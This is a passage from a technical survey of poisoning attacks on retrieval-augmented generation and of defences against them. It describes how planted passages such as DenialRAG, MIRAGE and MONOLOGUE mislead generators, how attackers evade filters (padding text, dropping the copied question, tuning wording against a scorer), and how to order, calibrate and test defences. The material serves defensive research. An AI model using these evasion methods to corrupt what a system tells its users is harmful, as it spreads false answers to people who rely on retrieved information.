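*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a passage of at most 100 words that names the right answer, rejects it and gives a reason why earlier sources got it wrong. Earlier attackers tended to avoid mentioning the right answer, in case this led the generator to answer from its training. Removing the denial lowered average attack success by 17 points, so naming and rejecting the right answer seems to help the attacker. Without a defence, the attack succeeded for 86% to 94% of questions with Mistral-7B. With GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, it succeeded for 31% to 44%, while CorruptRAG-AK succeeded for 69% to 91%. A more capable model may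 recognise a false denial of a fact from its training data, but it has less basis for rejecting a claim that the fact has since changed.

Zhurekbay and colleagues also ran single-passage attacks against published defences. The attack success rates in the table are averages over six generators and three datasets. RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups, gets an answer from each group separately and combines the answers.

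| Attack, one passage | No defence | TrustRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 53% | 50% | 19% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 74% | 61% | 20% |
| DenialRAG | 76% | 44% | 18% |

The first row shows how much TrustRAG depends on repetition. It had cut the success rate of the five-passage version of PoisonedRAG to a few per cent, but it barely affected the single-passage version. It did better against DenialRAG, perhaps because an explicit denial clearly contradicts the generator's own knowledge, which makes it easier for TrustRAG's second stage to catch.

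RobustRAG did much better because one planted passage can directly affect only one group. Some of the remaining failures may not come from the attacks. On HotpotQA, attack success rates under RobustRAG were similar whichever attack was used, as they would be if the system sometimes gave the attacker's answer by mistake. RobustRAG needs enough clean groups to outweigh the poisoned ones. In the HotpotQA tests in *Divide and Doubt*, where nearly all the retrieved passages were planted, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded against it 68% of the time. A diversity rule that limits an attacker to one or two passages could therefore help this kind of defence, even where the rule can't stop the attack by itself.

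### An attacker who doesn't know the question

Unlike CorruptRAG and DenialRAG, *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) does not need a target question in advance. The attacker starts from a genuine document, such as a news article or a medical guideline, and uses language models to predict what different kinds of readers might ask about it. The attacker then works those questions into an altered version of the document, refines it against stand-in models, and plants only that one document. This requires no knowledge of the target's users, retriever or generator.

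Chen and colleagues tested the attack on collections of long medical, financial and news documents, with three retrievers and three generators. They report that it succeeded more often than earlier attacks and was harder to detect.

Two weaknesses described earlier also apply here. The planted document begins as a version of a genuine one, so a duplicate filter may delete the original as a near copy. Because the planted document is meant to match many questions, it may appear only once in each list of results, and a rule applied to one list at a time would then have no repetition to detect.

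If the system splits a long planted document into chunks, several may reach the top-k, but a cap on passages per document would limit how many do. The attacker can't avoid the cap by varying the wording, because the chunks still come from the same document.

### One false passage among correct ones

A single planted passage has to compete with the correct evidence the system retrieves, but there may not be much of it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the top five passages retrieved for each of 50 Natural Questions queries with no attack. For most queries, fewer than three of the five passages supported the right answer.

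They then added five passages supporting the right answer to each question and gave the generator ten passages instead of five. The table shows attack success before and after these changes.

| Attack, one passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 69% → 14% | 83% → 1% | 69% → 17% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 97% → 80% | 98% → 74% | 92% → 72% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 95% → 81% | 97% → 74% | 96% → 77% |

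Correct passages nearly defeat an attack that only asserts a falsehood. They have much less effect on CorruptRAG, whose poisoned passage tells the generator to expect sources that disagree. Larger numbers of correct passages helped more in the RSB tests.

Adding passages without regard to what they support is a weaker defence. Zhurekbay and colleagues placed DenialRAG's passage among up to nineteen ordinary retrieved passages from Natural Questions. Between having the planted passage alone and having it with nineteen others, attack success rose from 87% to 93% with Mistral-7B and fell from 86% to 83% with Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the nineteen probably didn't contain the right answer. Moving the planted passage up or down in a list of five also made little difference.

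These results are mostly discouraging for diversity enforcement. When only one passage is planted, any agreeing passages the rule removes are likely to be correct. Those correct passages protect well against a simple false assertion and a little against CorruptRAG. Diversity helps only when it replaces repeated or irrelevant text with passages that support the right answer, and similarity doesn't measure whether a passage supports the right answer.

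### What evasion costs the attacker

Defenders can reply that a filter doesn't have to be perfect. An attacker who used to paste in copies of one passage must now write varied passages, check them and perhaps set up several accounts. The defence works if this extra effort outweighs what the attacker gains from a false answer.

The limited evidence suggests that writing the passages takes little computing. Lee and Kim used about 54 hours of GPU time to generate and check their passages, or a little over a minute for each of the 2,982 groups of six they kept. *Divide and Doubt* allows up to three attempts at each set of five passages, with up to five rounds of repairs per attempt and at most two passages changed per round. A small commercial model therefore writes at most 15 first drafts and 30 accepted rewrites per question. GuardRAG's adaptive attacker worked on a similar scale, writing fifteen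 passages and keeping five. Adapting *SilentRetrieval* to a re-ranker took more computing, but still less than an hour per document.

Failed attempts also add to an attacker's work. On HotpotQA with TrustRAG, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded for 2.3% of questions, so an attacker would have to target about 43 questions for each success. The passages from *Divide and Doubt* succeeded for 29%, which reduces the number to between three and four. With no defence, it is just over one. The filter therefore multiplies the work by about forty for an attacker who hasn't prepared for it and by about three for one who has. This matters to an attacker who would accept a false answer to any of many questions. A prepared attacker who cares about only one question has a 29% chance if that question is typical, and may be able to try again with new passages.

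An attacker's main expense is probably getting text into the corpus, which none of these experiments measures. Editing a public wiki may be free, but an attacker may be unable to get a verified account at a news publisher. Zhang and colleagues argue that planting several passages per question is costly and easier to detect, but they give no figures for either.

If they are right, limits on similarity and source make multi-passage attacks less attractive and push attackers towards planting one passage, which needs one account and one successful edit. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, MONOLOGUE, which presents the right answer as historically correct and the false one as an official correction. For each target, the attacker asks six questions to learn which sources the system trusts, plants one document and asks one final question to check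 the result. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded for 82% of questions on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 40% on MS-MARCO.

The argument that similarity rules make attacks harder is therefore strongest where write access is scarce and correct evidence is plentiful. An attacker then struggles to plant more than one passage, and that passage has to overcome several that contradict it. In a corpus that anyone can edit, with only one or two good passages per question, planting a single passage is the easiest attack, and similarity rules can't detect it.

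## Ordering the steps, setting thresholds and testing the result

The defences described so far fail against different attacks, so an operator will usually combine several. Their order matters because each step processes only the previous step's output.

### An order for the steps

No study appears to have tested the whole sequence below. The order follows from what each step needs from the others.

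1. Clean the query. Every later similarity score depends on the query's vector, and a rewriter may carry a fluent injected instruction into its paraphrase.
2. Search with the cleaned query and any rewording of it, then merge the rankings. Keeping the original limits the harm if the rewriter drops a name or an error code.
3. Over-fetch. The remaining steps all discard passages, so the pool has to cover their combined losses. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, fetch 3k candidates for their filter, RAGuard, and fetch more if it removes everything. For k = 5 that is fifteen candidates. A system that also removes duplicates and caps sources needs a larger pool, perhaps fifty.
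4. Remove duplicates, starting with exact copies because hashing is so cheap. This stops harmless copies of one page from forming a group that step 6 would delete.
5. Cap the number of passages per source. Without the cap, several chunks of one official manual could also form such a group.
6. Check the remaining passages for suspicious groups. The published filters work on short lists, so this step should receive only the best ten or so.
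7. Select the final k, by relevance alone or with MMR.

Steps 5 and 6 can conflict. If one account plants five similar passages, a cap of two leaves two of them, which is below GuardRAG's minimum group size of three. A group check that ran first might have deleted all five. The cap can avoid this by recording how many passages it dropped from each unverified source, so that the group check counts the dropped passages as group members without restoring them.

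### Where a relevance re-ranker belongs

Many systems also use a cross-encoder to re-rank passages by relevance, which is particularly useful after a query has been reworded. *Out of Style* (2025), a study of how changes in a query's style affect RAG systems, found that re-ranking improved retrieval by an average of 16.56% for rewritten queries and 7.40% for the originals.

A re-ranker that runs after MMR can bring poisoned passages back. In the earlier MMR example, the pool held five near-identical poisoned passages and four less relevant clean ones. At λ = 0.5, MMR selected one poisoned passage and all four clean ones. Suppose MMR instead selects seven passages and a re-ranker keeps the best five. MMR runs out of clean passages after its fifth selection, so its seven include three poisoned ones. If the re-ranker orders passages by the original relevance scores, it keeps those three and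 only two clean ones, so most of the passages the generator receives are poisoned.

Source caps and duplicate filters don't have this problem. If a pool contains at most two passages from each source, so does any selection from it. MMR provides no such guarantee, because it only determines the order in which passages enter the selection. It should therefore run last and use the re-ranker's scores to measure relevance. *Paper Circle* (2026), a system for finding research papers, follows this order. It can fetch 200 candidates by keyword and re-rank them with a cross-encoder, and it applies MMR as post-processing.

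The re-ranker should also run before the source cap. The cap keeps only the highest-ranked passages from each source, so if the ranking is poor, it may discard the passage that contains the answer. With this order, the re-ranker has to process more passages, but removing exact copies first reduces the number.

### How long the steps take

Kumar and Sahaym timed several filters on a desktop processor, with ten candidates per query. Duplicate removal took 0.4 milliseconds, RAGDefender 19 and TrustRAG's clustering stage 125. RAGuard and a plain perplexity filter each took about half a second, because both run a language model over every passage. ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check took 7.3 seconds.

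Rewording is likely to be the slowest query-side step. If a rewording call took 600 milliseconds and a search took 50, rewording would increase retrieval time from 50 to 650 milliseconds. Duplicate removal, RAGDefender and the small re-ranker in *SilentRetrieval* would together add about 140 milliseconds, although this estimate combines timings from different machines. Since rewording also did little against most poisoned passages, it is the first step to drop when time is short. The system can also set a deadline and continue with the original query's results if the paraphrase arrives late.

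### Setting thresholds on clean traffic

RAGuard shows how an operator can set thresholds without examples of poisoned passages. It splits each passage in two and measures the perplexity of both parts. It removes the passage if the difference between the two perplexities is unusually large in either direction, if either perplexity is unusually high, or if the passage is unusually similar to the query. Cheng and colleagues sample 1,000 texts from the corpus and set each cut-off so that 2.5% of them lie beyond it.

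Taken literally, this procedure can't work for similarity to the query. In the Natural Questions corpus of 2.68 million passages, about 67,000 would score above the 97.5th percentile. The fifteen passages the retriever returns are the most similar, so the filter would remove them all. Cheng and colleagues report that, with no attack under way, RAGuard removed only 4.3% of clean passages on that corpus, so their code presumably sets the threshold differently. An operator should calibrate on the passages that the retriever returns for clean queries, as Kumar and Sahaym did in their version of RAGuard.

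False positives accumulate across checks. RAGuard's rules have four cut-offs of 2.5% each, which allows a total of up to 10%, and Kumar and Sahaym measured 9.8%. The same happens across separate filters. If one wrongly removes 3.9% of clean passages and the next 5.7%, and their mistakes are independent, together they remove

1 − (1 − 0.039)(1 − 0.057) ≈ 9.4%

The calibration sample also has to be large enough for the chosen false-positive rate. Kumar and Sahaym used at most 200 clean passages to set most thresholds, so their 99th percentile was the second-highest score in the sample. Even with 1,000 passages and ten false positives, the 95% interval around the 1% estimate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. It would be wider in practice because passages retrieved for the same query tend to resemble each other.

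Some filters output a probability p that a passage is poisoned. An operator can then derive the threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Passing the passage has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. If a miss is ρ times as costly as a false alarm, blocking is cheaper when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with ρ = 10 it is about 0.09.

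This rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate for real traffic. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their own scorer on a set of candidates in which 34% were poisoned. If only one candidate in a thousand were poisoned in service, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real probability of about 0.002, and a passage would need a score of about 0.98 to reach a real probability of 0.09. Applying the 0.09 threshold directly to the scores would therefore block far too many clean passages.

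### When a filter learns how the test was built

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a preprint from October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym ask whether published filters detect false content or only features of the test attacks. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question in front of every passage it inserts, but its released archive stores the passages without the question. Researchers who run the code and researchers who load the archive therefore test their defences on different attacks.

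When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from the released Natural Questions passages, RAGuard's miss rate, the share of retrieved poison it let through, rose from 0.191 to 0.763. The attack was still viable, since 93% of the passages reached the top ten, compared with 99% before. The 93% figure comes from a corpus of about 24,000 documents, and Kumar and Sahaym expect it to be lower in a corpus of millions. In Zou and colleagues' full-size test, the false account alone still took about half of the top five places.

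The table compares several filters with a check that only looks for the exact question in the passage. The false-positive rates are for general, medical, financial and legal corpora attacked with PoisonedRAG.

| Filter | Poison missed, with question | Poison missed, without question | Average false-positive rate | Range across corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 24.4% | 1.4–66.5% |
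| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 5.7% | 2.5–11.9% |
| Duplicate removal | 67.8% | 98.9% | 3.9% | 0–15.0% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 9.8% | 6.5–11.5% |
| Exact-question check | 0% | 88.2% | 8.9% | 0.5–29.8% |

When the poisoned passages contained the question, the exact-question check missed fewer of them on Natural Questions than RAGuard did. A high detection rate on such passages is therefore weak evidence that a filter would detect other kinds of false text. TrustRAG and RAGDefender depend less on the question because they look for similarity among the passages. But that similarity also comes partly from the test, which plants five similar passages for every question.

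The medical poison was also shorter than nearly all the clean documents, so counting words was enough to catch every poisoned passage. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the poison to a normal length with shuffled words, the miss rate rose from 0% to 83% for TrustRAG's first stage and from 0% to 98.6% for their own scorer.

After the padding, their scorer still had an AUROC of 0.953, meaning that a randomly chosen poisoned passage had a 95.3% chance of getting a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. But nearly all the poisoned passages had dropped below the threshold. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false positives would have reduced the miss rate to 32%. Once they had also removed the question, AUROC fell to about 0.5, the value for random guessing, so recalibration couldn't help.

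A published AUROC is little help in judging a filter unless the paper also gives the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning, and 12 gave no false-positive rate at that threshold. Eight of the 21 verifiably used PoisonedRAG passages containing the target question, and five instead used poison with unusual length or repetition.

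Their own measurements have limits too. They generated the poison for three of the four corpora from templates, tested 40 questions per condition, and used one retriever with no re-ranker. They also reimplemented seven of the published defences, and an earlier draft reported a wrong result for one of these because of a calibration error. For TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender, they repeated the Natural Questions test with the released code. With ten candidates, TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the poison with the question and 98.0% without it, while RAGDefender removed 88.4% and 83.0%.

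False-positive rates also vary between studies. Kumar and Sahaym found that TrustRAG's released first stage removed 12.2% of clean passages on Natural Questions. Cheng and colleagues measured a rate of 20.5% for TrustRAG without an attack and 55.2% under PoisonedRAG. Operators can't assume that any of these rates will hold in service.

### Testing clean traffic first

The test should begin without an attack, on real queries that were not used to set the thresholds. The operator records clean accuracy, the false-positive rate at the deployed threshold, and the share of queries the system refuses to answer.

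Refusals can make a defence look better than it is. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested three defence layers on 150 questions about UK building regulations. The first layer filtered retrieved text by provenance, the second checked relations in a knowledge graph, and the third compared the answer with its cited evidence. Every configuration with the third layer met the target for attack success, but did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned queries. These configurations also reduced clean accuracy by up to 74 points.

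The next stage is to test each step alone and then add the steps in order, using the same questions throughout. Cheng and colleagues tested rewording and duplicate removal separately against PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, rewording raised the share of correct answers from 0% to 17.5%, and duplicate removal raised it to 13.2%. These gains can't be added to predict the effect of using both, because both might correct the answers to the same questions. The experiment by He covered all eight on-off combinations of the three layers, which interacted so strongly that no single figure described what each contributed. The seven steps above would give 128 combinations. Adding the steps one at a time and then removing each one from the full system would take fewer runs.

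### Counting what a defence prevents and introduces

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compare four answers to each question: with and without poison, and with and without the defence. This reveals cases in which the defence itself leads to the attacker's answer. If P is the share of poisoned queries on which the defence prevents that answer and J the share on which it introduces it, the net reduction is

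N = P − J

With one poisoned passage per HotpotQA question, an adaptation of TrustRAG prevented the attacker's answer for 20 of 100 questions but introduced it for 20 others. The number of questions that received the attacker's answer stayed at 60, so counting only the prevented cases would have made the defence look useful when it had no net effect.

Those figures count any answer that contains the attacker's text, even if the answer rejects it. Dahal and Xiong read the 20 answers in which the defence had supposedly introduced the false claim and found that only 6 endorsed it. By an LLM judge's count, the system endorsed the attacker's answer in 35 cases without the defence and 11 with it. The same outputs therefore show either no benefit or a large one, depending on whether the test counts every appearance of the attacker's text or only endorsements.

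The judge is not reliable enough to use alone. Its verdict on whether an answer endorsed the false claim matched that of human reviewers in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a definite one, but it gave no definite verdict in 26 others. On clean HotpotQA questions, it gave no definite verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers were correct. An operator should have people check a sample that includes every kind of case in which the defence changed the result.

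The run with neither poison nor defence is also needed as a baseline. On HotpotQA, 17 of 100 clean answers already contained the attacker's text, so a reported success rate of 17% could mean that the attack had no effect.

### Varying the number of poisoned passages

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that look for unusual gaps or spread in the retrieval scores of the top five passages. They set the thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on clean queries. With one poisoned passage per HotpotQA question, two of the detectors each caught 59 of the 60 answers containing the attacker's text. With five poisoned passages per question, they caught none of the 96 such answers. This is probably because a single poisoned passage scores well above the clean ones, whereas five fill the whole list and have similar scores.

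Group filters have the opposite weakness, since GuardRAG can't delete a group of fewer than three passages. Testing only one poison budget can make either kind of defence look nearly perfect or useless. A reasonable series is one, two, three and five poisoned passages per question, then enough to fill the over-fetched pool.

Tests with few poisoned passages matter most for diversity rules, which often leave one such passage in place. In all 96 cases of Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test with five poisoned passages, at least one passage was enough by itself to reproduce the attacker's text. This doesn't mean that every passage could do so, but when only one was planted, that passage was still enough in 60 cases.

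### Adaptive attacks and current generators

The last attack in the test should come from someone who knows the defence. This attacker should start with changes that take little effort: removing the copied question, matching the usual passage length, varying the wording, and spreading the passages across several sources. After each change, the tester has to confirm that the passages still reach the candidate pool and still make the false claim, because a passage that evades the filter but ranks too low to be retrieved is not a successful attack.

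In a stronger attack, the attacker learns from the filter's decisions. Kumar and Sahaym allowed 500 attempts per document to find wording that their own scorer would accept, and 97.7% of the documents then passed. They ran the same documents against other filters without adapting them further. RAGuard missed 90%, RAGDefender 37% and TrustRAG's first stage 7%, though TrustRAG also removed 49% of the clean passages. An attacker who tuned the documents to one of those filters could do better. After the changes, only 87% of the documents were still retrieved.

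An unsuccessful adaptive attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. The adaptive attack in He's experiment did no better than ordinary poison, but this may be due to a weak attack as much as to a strong defence.

Testers should use the generator they will deploy, because many published results rest on older ones. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 by default, Dahal and Xiong used Llama 3 and Mistral models from 2024, and Kumar and Sahaym's secondary test of answers used a model with only half a billion parameters. Even the newest generators in *GuardRAG* date from 2025. Testers who save the passages that reach the prompt can try a new generator on them without repeating the retrieval tests.

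### When the defence causes more errors than it prevents

Suppose a defence cuts attack success from 75% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy by 2 percentage points. Out of 10,000 queries, attackers have targeted 10. The defence prevents

10 × (0.75 − 0.05) = 7

of the attacker's answers, and it causes

9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

errors on other questions. The defence looks excellent in an attack test, yet the system gives many more wrong answers with it than without it.

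Let t be the share of queries that attackers target, Δ the reduction in attack success, c the loss of clean accuracy, and h the harm of an attacker's answer relative to an ordinary error. The defence breaks even when t · Δ · h = (1 − t) · c, or

t = c / (hΔ + c)

With h = 1, this is 0.02 / 0.72, so attackers would have to target about 2.8% of queries. If an attacker's answer is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error (h = 10), the figure falls to about 0.28%. For a false drug dose or a fraudulent payment address, h could be even higher.

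The same formula gives the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. If attackers target one query in a thousand, the defence may reduce accuracy by no more than 0.07 points at h = 1 and 0.7 points at h = 10. A defence that runs only when it detects repetition can stay within these limits more easily. If it ran on a tenth of legitimate queries and reduced accuracy on those by the same average amount, the overall loss would be 0.2 points instead of 2. The break-even rate at h = 1 would then be about 0.28%, provided the defence still ran during attacks.

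The calculation counts each prevented attack as a correct answer gained, which overstates the benefit if the system refuses or makes a different mistake. Refusals need their own penalty, probably smaller than the one for a wrong answer.

A test with 100 questions is also too small to measure c. Suppose the defence turns 4% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, a net loss of 2 points. With 100 questions, the standard error of that loss is about 2.4 points, larger than the loss itself. It takes about 600 questions to reduce the standard error to 1 point. The attack rate t is harder to estimate, but an audit can give an upper bound. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen queries and find no attack, the true rate is probably below 0.1%.

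### Three kinds of deployment

These considerations lead to different settings for a company's own documents, a wiki that anyone can edit, and web search.

| | Closed company corpus | Open wiki | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | Provenance checks, exact-copy removal | Near-copy removal, caps per editor and article | Near-copy removal, cap per domain |
| On when triggered | MMR | MMR, group deletion for unverified accounts | MMR, group deletion for unverified sources |
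| Most important clean test | Answers found in one document | Articles with one main editor | Several reports of one event |
| Most important attack test | False amendment from a trusted account | One planted passage | Varied passages from several domains |

In all three, the system should check the complete search string for added text, but remove only what is clearly hostile.

A closed corpus has known authors, so the operator can control what enters the index. In He's main configuration, excluding retrieved text from unregistered documents caused no measurable loss of clean accuracy, although a variant lost 32 points. However, the system also built a knowledge graph from the same documents, and an excluded document's wording could still reach the generator through the graph's descriptions. Provenance checks therefore work best before indexing, and must cover summaries and graphs as well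 as the original text.

Always-on MMR is a poor fit for such a corpus. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that it consistently lowered nDCG@10 in single-domain collections. Group deletion is also risky where several internal documents repeat the same correct policy.

Company documents also change, and a defence has to accept real amendments while rejecting false ones. He's system repeated a fabricated amendment notice in all 18 answers tested, often alongside the right value. A test that checked only the value would have scored those answers as correct. The test set should include both kinds of amendment, and the reviewer should check which edition each answer relies on.

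On an open wiki, a per-editor cap needs the shared allowance for unverified accounts described earlier. Similarity limits are still worthwhile against careless attackers, but the test has to include attacks that plant a single passage and attacks that plant several passages worded differently. It should also include open-ended questions, since *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that most poisoning studies use questions with a clearly right answer. For passages that are accurate but one-sided, the operator has to measure whether they change the answer's balance.

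Web search returns many republished copies of the same article, so duplicate removal and conditional MMR will act more often. It may also return many correct passages on well-covered subjects, which Zhang and colleagues found to weaken most attacks. Group deletion could reduce that protection, as GuardRAG's test with paraphrases of correct passages showed. Hybrid retrieval can keep some planted pages from ranking highly, but it needs to be tested against text that copies the query's keywords.

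Web results also change between runs, so the tester should save the retrieved pages and have the defended and undefended systems answer from the same evidence. The tester should also collect new clean results regularly to check whether the thresholds still produce the intended false-positive rate.
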